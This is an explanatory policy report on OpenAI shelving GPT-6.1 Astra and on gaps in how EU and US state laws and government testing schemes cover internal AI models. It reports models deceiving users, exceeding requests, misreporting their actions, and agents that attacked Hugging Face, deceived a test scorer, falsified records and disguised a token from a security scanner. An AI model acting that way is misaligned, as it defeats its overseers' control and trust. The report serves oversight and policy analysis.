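Less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October and was meant to handle more complex work with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model showed a high level of deception and a willingness to go beyond a user's request without checking back. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done.

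OpenAI called the first Astra its most aligned model to date and singled out how well it stayed within the limits of a task. Within weeks, the next version fell short on that point. Good behaviour in one model does not always carry over to an updated version, so companies need to test each new version, including those that only staff will use.

The decision counts in favour of OpenAI's process, because the company found the fault before customers did and gave up a planned launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. But OpenAI again set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result without publishing the scores. Nobody outside could have shown that the company was wrong if it had judged the model just good enough.

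The Tribune reports that when an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee began investigating three minutes later. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI responded much better than it had before the Hugging Face break-in.

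Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two explanations for the choice that are not entirely consistent. Jain told reporters that the company wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in a product. But according to Rai, Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If the bar for release is higher, a model can fail it and still be acceptable for internal use.

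OpenAI reportedly kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further training, so it does not have to repeat pretraining, the stage that produced it. Whether reusing the base model is safe depends on which stage caused the model's faults. If reinforcement learning taught the model to overstep its instructions, the company can repeat that stage with better rewards, but if the tendency comes from pretraining, every model built on the same base may inherit it. OpenAI tries to prevent such faults at both stages. For the first Astra, it credited changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

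By early December, OpenAI had published system cards for a GPT-6.2 generation, which included tests for overstepping restrictions and misleading users. So shelving GPT-6.1 only delayed the product line by weeks or months.

### Should a company keep a model it considers unsafe to release?

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model can delete the model, keep it for study or let staff work with it. Deletion removes the risk that someone steals or misuses the model, but it also destroys the best example of the fault. OpenAI could build tests from the long-running model's failures because it still had the model and could run it again under new safeguards. A company that deleted every misbehaving model would know less about why models misbehave and might well produce the same fault again.

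Keeping the model also helps with defence. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes and contact agents they should not be able to reach. A weaker model might miss an opening that the next generation would find. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If competitors or hostile states have equally capable models, a developer without one will find it harder to protect itself.

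A company can also stop a model more easily while it is only used in-house. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system called the Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone has to notice the problem first.

The arguments against keeping the model are strongest when staff use it for real work. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions. A customer using such a model may lose files or receive a false report. An AI company that uses it to run experiments may draw the wrong conclusion about how to train its next model, and an engineer who relies on the model's summary may not notice the error. Such faults are therefore a reason to limit staff use more tightly than public use, even though far fewer people are involved.

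A company that has paid for a model it can't sell has a commercial reason to use it internally, most obviously to speed up research. Nobody outside the company will complain about the model's mistakes. Withholding a model may look cautious to customers, but it can leave a more capable model in use with less scrutiny than a product would get. Releasing such models, as Patel demands, would solve the scrutiny problem, but it would also give dangerous cyber abilities to anyone who found a way around the filters.

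The best compromise is to keep such a model for study and bar staff from using it for anything else. OpenAI's stages allow for this, since a model can remain in research, inside a sandbox and cut off from the internet, without moving to internal deployment. The definition of internal use that annawang proposed draws a similar line. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model held for study still needs effective containment. A company would also have to resist the temptation to call ordinary work research. Only OpenAI knows how its staff use GPT-6.1 Astra, although anyone can check that the model is not on sale.

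## Do the laws reach models that are never released?

None of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval for a model it keeps in-house, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These laws mostly require companies to write down how they manage risk and to give some information to a government office. The four that matter here are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four apply to internal models to some extent, but an official who read everything a company must file under them might still not know that a particular model existed.

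Kwon and Casper examined the European, Californian and New York rules, along with a bill in the US Congress, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. Second, companies assess their systems at set times, but an internal system may change every day. Third, the developer knows what its internal models can do and how staff use them, but the regulator does not. Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to the rules for ordinary products, under which most of a company's legal duties begin when it sells the product.

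In a hypothetical case, a Californian company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold above which the three state laws apply. Its staff, some of whom work in New York, Chicago and Paris, use the model for programming and AI research from 1 January to 30 September 2027. The company retrains the model every week and never sells it.

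The four laws have different start dates. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

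Kwon and Casper's paper predates Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster, although some of its most important duties begin a year later.

### Does in-house use count?

The EU's AI Act probably does cover models that are never released, though indirectly. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The imagined system would therefore seem to fall under the law because of the staff in Paris. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but this system is already doing the company's work. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research,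 and a company might argue that a model doing AI research qualifies. Kwon and Casper respond that the exemption is for systems such as models built to study safety, and that speeding up the development of commercial products should not qualify.

The Act also treats a model and the system around it separately. Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, which the imagined company never does. But under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting the model to the company's code and tools would normally be enough. Kwon and Casper find this reading persuasive but note that key boundaries remain untested.

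The state laws address internal use more explicitly. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding outsiders who mainly develop or evaluate the model. The imagined company therefore never has to publish the transparency report required when a developer deploys a new model. But it must publish a safety framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". New York and Illinois copied these provisions almost word for word.

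Kwon and Casper object that neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensively". The word might refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the output. The definition matters for cases like the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, which only a few OpenAI employees used but which the company ran as a large number of agents. Nine months of daily work would surely count as extensive, and the word appears only in the rule on reviewing safeguards. The duty to send the government regular summaries applies to any internal use, extensive or not.

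More seriously, the state laws don't define "internal use" either. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the summaries need only cover risk from internal use. A company could argue that training runs and evaluations are development and leave them out of the summaries. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during evaluation or training. Theft of stored weights might fall outside the summaries for the same reason, though the published framework has to address it.

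Whether a law applies can also depend on location. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it covers the imagined model if the New York staff count as operating it there. A company could probably avoid the act for one model by keeping that model's users and computers outside the state. California's law has no such limit, and Illinois ties only its registration duty to activity in the state. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Taken literally, that would exclude a developer with only in-house models, but the statutes are worded differently.

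Only a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish a framework or file summaries about its internal use of models. Safe Superintelligence plans to release nothing before it has built a superintelligence, so it has no product to earn that revenue from. Even if it trained the most powerful model in the world, it would not have to publish a framework or file these summaries. It would have to report serious incidents, but that duty would be hard to enforce because the civil penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers.

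### Thirty-nine versions and three summaries

The imagined company produces about 39 versions of its model in 39 weeks. Under the state laws' normal schedule, it files three summaries in that time, or one for about every 13 versions.

Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model has no release dates to prompt the developer to test it again. A company may train it further on its own code, connect it to more tools, let it work with other models, or split it into variants for different teams. An experiment may gradually become something the company depends on. An assessment that was accurate in January can therefore be badly out of date by March.

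The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this. It is a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories must assess each model throughout its life and update their report on it when its abilities change materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computing power to use when it runs. But the company decides what is material. It must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

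Small changes can add up without ever meeting such a test. Suppose that each weekly retraining makes the imagined model 1 per cent better on some dangerous task, and that the company reassesses it after any improvement of 10 per cent. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, it never has to reassess the model, even though after 39 weeks the model is about 47 per cent better than at the start (1.01 to the power 39). If it instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, it has to reassess the model in the tenth week. A company that sets its own criteria could choose either method.

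Kwon and Casper describe the Californian and New York laws as combining regular reports with triggers that each company defines for itself. In the final texts, however, the triggers apply to the public transparency report, which is due only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, so they have no effect on a model that stays in-house. Even if the imagined model changed greatly in January, the company would not have to tell any of the three states until its next summary, unless there was a reportable incident.

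### How can a regulator ask about a model it has never heard of?

An investigation normally starts when a regulator notices something. For a model on sale, that may be complaints from users or a competitor's test results. The regulator then establishes that the law applies, demands documents, checks them and, if necessary, imposes a penalty. Kwon and Casper argue that this process becomes circular for an internal model. To show that the law applies, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into training and what staff use the model for. The company has this information, but the regulator can't compel the company to disclose it without first showing that the law applies.

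The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. These would reveal far more than anything the states collect, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model used only inside the company. A company could ignore the duty to cooperate for years, and the department would probably find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

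The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and was still a proposal in January 2026. Congress had apparently not passed it by late July, when Transformer reviewed the rules on internal use, discussed only state laws, and described SB 53 as the only one in effect. A federal scheme for testing models exists, but companies take part voluntarily.

Officials know which companies can train frontier models, because training takes so much money and computing power that few can do it. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold at only a handful in 2026, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York also requires large developers to register every two years, and Illinois requires them to register every year. Both states will publish a list of registered developers. California has no register, but large developers there must file their summaries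 without being asked.

Officials learn from these duties which companies to watch, but not which models. The registration form covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, with no list of models. If officials don't know that the imagined model exists, they can't notice that a summary leaves it out.

### What the imagined company would file

| Law | What it files | When | With whom | Who may read it | Who can check it |
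|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed model report only if the model counts as placed on the market | Duties in force since August 2025 | The EU's regulators | The regulators | The regulators, who can request further documents |
| California, SB 53 | A public framework; confidential summaries; incident reports | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anyone can read the framework; only staff who need to know can read the summaries | No independent checker; the attorney general can sue |
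| New York, RAISE Act | Registration; a public framework; confidential summaries; incident reports | From January 2027; summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Authorised staff, and other government bodies if the office shares the summaries | No independent checker; the office can add reporting rules, and the attorney general can sue |
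| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration; confidential summaries; incident reports; later a public framework and an audit | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | Staff of both offices who need to know | An independent auditor, from 2028; the attorney general can sue |

The uncertainty in the European row affects whether regulators see detailed results about a model's abilities. Under the Code, a company includes those results in a model report, which is due when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, regulators mainly receive the safety framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms. But if Recital 97 works as they suggest, the imagined model would count as placed on the market, and the company should file a model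 report too. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about internal models. Recital 97 is part of the law's preamble, which only guides interpretation, so a company could defend the narrower reading until a court or the regulator settles the question.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor examines whether the company has followed its framework and filed its summaries, and can see all the material reasonably necessary to do so, including unredacted documents. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that none of the state laws sets a minimum standard for safety practices. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

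The Illinois audit requirement begins three months after the company stops using the imagined model, too late to apply to it. If staff had used the model in 2028 instead, the auditor could have read the assessments behind the summaries. The laws of California and New York give nobody outside the company that right. Illinois officials would see less than the auditor, because they would receive a redacted copy of the audit report, which the company must also publish.

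### What is in an internal-use summary?

Each state requires large developers to provide "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

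The laws set no further requirements for the summary's contents. A summary need not list the company's internal models, give test scores, or state how many people and agents use a model and what the model can access. The imagined company could cover all its models in one general text. It also need not attach the assessment, the data or its records of incidents. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators have no technical means of verifying what they receive.

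The word "any" weakens the duty further, because a company that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. The company must follow its published framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal use, but it writes that framework itself and can choose how often to make an assessment. In California, a company can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York requires its office to agree to any other schedule. The wording in Illinois is less clear but also mentions the agency's agreement.

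All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the ban is not limited to public statements. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

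Little is known about how the summaries have worked. California's have been due since the start of 2026, but the only published sign of what happens to them comes from Transformer, which found that a single AI science adviser at the Office of Emergency Services was responsible for reviewing them. Woodside told the publication that there is "no way to know from the outside" what companies write. His organisation was one of the bill's sponsors, according to a California Legislature floor analysis, so he has no obvious reason to criticise the law unfairly.

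Transformer jokes that if a company's summary admitted to some outrageous danger, the adviser could only send a strongly worded email to the attorney general, and even the governor could not force the company to act. SB 53 does indeed give the state no power to stop a dangerous use. But the joke slightly understates what the state can do afterwards, because the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the state. The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026. However, a company that honestly reports a serious danger and has followed its own framework has not obviously broken this law.

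The public will not learn much more from the official annual reports. California's first report is due from 1 January 2027 and has to cover incidents, in anonymous and combined form, but not the summaries. New York's reports begin a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029. New York and Illinois let officials include anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so officials there could describe in general terms what the summaries contain.

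### Why the summaries are confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the reports on internal use public. Companies opposed this fiercely, and lawmakers dropped the requirement in negotiations, Transformer reports. The California Legislature gave a different reason in the act itself, finding that some of what companies and employees tell the state in these assessments and reports might endanger the public or make an incident harder to handle if it became public. The California constitution requires such findings when a law limits public access to official documents, so the passage doesn't show how much the companies' opposition influenced the decision.

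Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Kwon and Casper accept that models, training methods and tests are legitimate trade secrets, and that information given to a government can reach competitors through a security breach or a request under transparency laws. Anthropic removed details of its research methods from METR's report because of the same worry. Disclosure can also create a security risk, since a full account of an internal model's abilities and weak points would help a thief decide which company to attack and how.

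These reasons are convincing for some of the information but not all of it. A description of an unrepaired weakness in a sandbox should stay secret. It is harder to see how the public would be endangered by knowing that a company was using a model above the size threshold, or when it started. SB 53 already has a way to separate the two kinds of information. A company may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details in documents it has to publish, such as its framework, if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. Lawmakers could have applied the same rule to the summaries. They wrote in the same act that public trust would benefit significantly from access to information about the abilities of frontier AI.

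Confidentiality rules also limit which officials can read the summaries. California exempts the summaries from its public records law and restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. The attorney general therefore has no clear right under the act to read them, even though the emergency office, which does read them, can't bring a case and the attorney general can. New York avoided this problem by allowing its office to share summaries with other government bodies and requiring it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

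### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Mackenzie Arnold, whose comment Transformer quotes, wrote that the break-in "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws. Only California's was in effect at the time, but all three use the same definition. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
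- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in caused no known injury, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only ground that might apply. Some of the agents planned to deceive the scorer of their test, and some falsified parts of the record. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit security weaknesses, not whether it will deceive its own developer.

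OpenAI would still have good arguments that it didn't have to report the break-in. A scorer is arguably a marking tool rather than a safety control, and the attack's main target was another company. The agents were also trying to pass a test, so OpenAI could deny that their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents had attacked a real company together without anyone's permission. Arnold was therefore right to write "seemingly", because OpenAI probably had no duty to report but the law's wording leaves room to argue otherwise.

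OpenAI's long-running model may come closer to the definition, even though it did much less damage. It split up a login token to disguise it from a security scanner, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's own controls. But it told the user what it was doing, and it would be hard to show that the disguise materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

If the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days from its discovery on 20 July to inform California. It told the public after one day. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This rule makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, but it would not help if nobody had read the logs. All three states allow only 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

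California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule does not require them to report to the state. New York would require developers to send it a copy of the federal report.

Members of the public can also file reports with California. Hugging Face could have told the state about the attack on 16 July, but it did not yet know whose model was responsible, and the state has to review only the reports that developers submit. The wording of the European Code seems to fit the case better. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories have to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage in a model's life, even if they never release it. The breach does not have to cause a death or a billion dollars in damage.

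### What employees may report

An employee who knows about an internal model may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a summary is incomplete. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. In court, an employee who was punished has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

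Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior officers, except those accused of wrongdoing, see the reports every quarter.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who used the imagined model every day and saw it evade its monitoring might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect some reports of lawbreaking. The definition of an incident used for this protection is slightly broader and includes the theft of weights that causes only property damage. The broader definition affects which employees the law protects, but not what the company has to report.

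The law also protects covered employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on the list, so these provisions would not protect the people who spoke to Axios in November. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list but leaves out California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

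## What do governments get to see before release?

The state laws give officials documents about a company's models but not the access they need to test them. In the United States, the main arrangement for giving officials that access is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

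Trump had called off an earlier signing of the order because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the version Trump signed set the limit at 30.

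### Which models does the order cover?

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category defined only by how good a model is at cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring this ability and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, the American agency for electronic spying and for protecting secret government networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other security and White House officials. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that secretly sabotaged its developer's research, would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking.

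A company can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered, give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the trusted partners who get it next. All of this is voluntary. The order expressly rules out a licensing or approval requirement, so a company can release a model without taking part. The NSA also can't test a model that a company uses in-house and doesn't disclose.

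### When do the 30 days start?

Under the order, developers can give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government itself counts as a trusted partner. The law firm Fenwick reads the order the same way in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and adds that public release typically follows the partner stage, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. News reports usually describe the scheme less specifically, as up to 30 days of access before a company releases a model.

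The period therefore depends on a date in the company's release plan, not on when training ends, when internal use begins or when the company discovers that the model is dangerous. Suppose a company's staff begin using a model on 1 March, and the company plans to release it to partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. The government's access would begin on 2 May at the earliest, 30 days before the partners get the model and after 62 days of internal use. Because 30 days is a maximum, the company could also offer only a week of access.

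OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, but he has not said when. The rollout to the first organisations began on 3 September. If those were the first trusted partners, a full 30-day review beforehand would have started on 4 August, when the model was already solving research problems.

The access provision counts back from a model's release date, so it never applies to a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Such a model comes under the scheme only if the company volunteers it. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these models. Its developer could still have asked the NSA for a designation, since the prototype was presumably "under development", and the order doesn't stop a company from sharing more than the scheme calls for.

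The order is less clear about whether officials who already have access to a model lose that access if the company cancels the release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, so a full review period would have started before OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Officials would have good reason to want to keep their access, because a government should know about a model that its own developer considers too deceptive to sell.

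The starting point is also vague because the government has published no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. A company might send a model to outside evaluators weeks before any customer gets it, as Anthropic did when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders can't tell whether this counts as a release to a trusted partner. If it does, the government should have seen the model first.

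### The older testing agreements

US officials were testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements.

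The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that companies also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. Five developers were taking part. Tom's Hardware concluded that these included every major American developer, although Meta was not among them.

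An "unreleased" model could be a product two weeks from launch or a prototype that will never be released. Public descriptions of the agreements focus on testing before deployment or public release, which suggests that most of the unreleased models were future products. CAISI may also have tested some models meant only for internal use, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The agency has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump told the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October, it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents in which agents get around the limits their operators have set. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices apply to training and evaluation,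 when most of the incidents of 2026 happened. Among other things, companies should confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and should notify the government.

The first piece of advice addresses OpenAI's mistake in July, when it resumed its cyber tests too soon. The second doesn't depend on a release plan, so it could alert officials to a model that the company never meant to sell. But the company would first have to notice the incident and then choose to report it.

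### A framework that few people have read

Under the order, officials had to design a framework for the voluntary reviews by 1 August, and the White House said it had met that deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House didn't publish the framework itself, although it isn't classified.

Accounts differ on who had seen it by then. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both could be right if the companies had seen an early version but not the final one. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the companies at the meeting reviewed "the current draft", although the White House had called the work complete.

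Little is known about the framework's contents. Semafor expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way. Another Semafor article cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. Neither account is based on a published text.

According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or say whether a company took part. The order also allows for nondisclosure requirements to protect the models that companies share. The public knows about Astra's review because Altman mentioned it to Axios, calling the process "productive". OpenAI had also shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it in June, according to TechCentral, and the public knows this only because OpenAI said so.

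American officials may therefore know a good deal about a model's hacking ability, including how it performs without its filters, while the public knows at most that someone tested it. But officials may know little about how the company uses the model internally. A cyber benchmark can't show how many agents the company runs, what they have access to or whether they are helping to train the next model, and the order has no provision for companies to report any of this.

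### Should the government publish it?

On 9 September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Their support is unusually broad for an American political letter, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that some parts may need to stay secret but want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

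Their central argument is that a government that sees the most capable models first may also be able to limit who else gets them, and that the public can't judge how officials use that power without knowing the rules. The order addresses part of this objection by ruling out a formal licence. But a request from the White House can have much the same effect as a licence, and OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

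The letter also warns that a framework known only to the largest companies may entrench them. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. These developers would have to decide whether to join a scheme without having read its terms, while their larger rivals could prepare their models for the review. This is the main complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). If the reviews cover only the top American models, the disadvantage is smaller for now, but it would grow as more developers reached that level.

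The signatories argue that Congress needs the text too, because it is considering its own rules for frontier models. In an earlier statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation made a comparison with banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation.

The best case for secrecy comes from a Semafor column. According to the column, the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. It isn't a hidden safety standard, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Early knowledge could help with both attack and defence in cyberspace, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. If the benchmarks and the exact threshold were public, a developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile states could learn which kinds of attack American officials worry about most.

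These are good reasons to keep the tests and detailed scores secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know which companies take part, what access they give or what counts as a trusted partner. The government left the framework unclassified, so it is hard to argue that publishing all of it would endanger national security, though it may contain business secrets. The column's argument is also a problem for anyone who relies on the reviews for protection, because if the reviews are mainly meant to give the government a head start, officials could consider one a success without making the model any safer.

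Experts outside the agencies could also check the government's work without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Involving them would add time and cost, and it wouldn't increase public trust unless the government at least said that the centres were involved.

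The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) has sued four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the scheme. It requested these records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the review, and asked the court to order their faster release. According to TechRadar, the group wants only unclassified records.

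The framework was still secret on 10 September. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the order contained no public definition of a covered model, and the administration doesn't appear to have published the framework since.

### What Britain and the EU can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to demand a model, so a company can decline, set conditions or offer access only shortly before launch. Like its American counterpart, it sometimes gets models with their protections switched off, as it did with Astra.

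But the institute publishes some of what it finds. Its results for Astra were considerably less favourable than OpenAI's own. They gave the public a second opinion on an important claim about the model's behaviour, but they appeared after the launch, too late to influence the decision to release it. In late 2024, the British and American institutes also published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including cyber tests of both models. A government can evidently publish a summary of its testing without giving away the tests.

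A company that doesn't like what the institute publishes can give it less access next time, so the institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. METR faced the same problem in its work at OpenAI.

The EU AI Office depends much less on developers' goodwill. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and has sent binding requests for information. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information needed to check that the developer is following the rules. If that isn't enough, it can demand access to the model, including the source code, and run its own evaluation. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

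The Act also helps the EU learn that a model exists. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, or after it becomes clear that the model will meet them. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and long before any release.

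All these powers depend on whether an in-house model counts as placed on the market, which is unsettled. A company that received a request about such a model could argue that the Act didn't apply, but it would be taking a considerable risk because it would have to be willing to defend that argument in court. The AI Office also doesn't approve models before release. It has to protect the trade secrets it receives, so the European public may see little of what officials learn from a request.

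| | What it can demand before release | What depends on the company's goodwill | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing scheme | Nothing | Access to the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and news that an internal model exists | What the company or the government chooses to say |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | All access to unreleased models | Some test results, sometimes after launch |
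| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model, if the AI Act applies | Anything about models outside the Act | Little, because officials must protect trade secrets |

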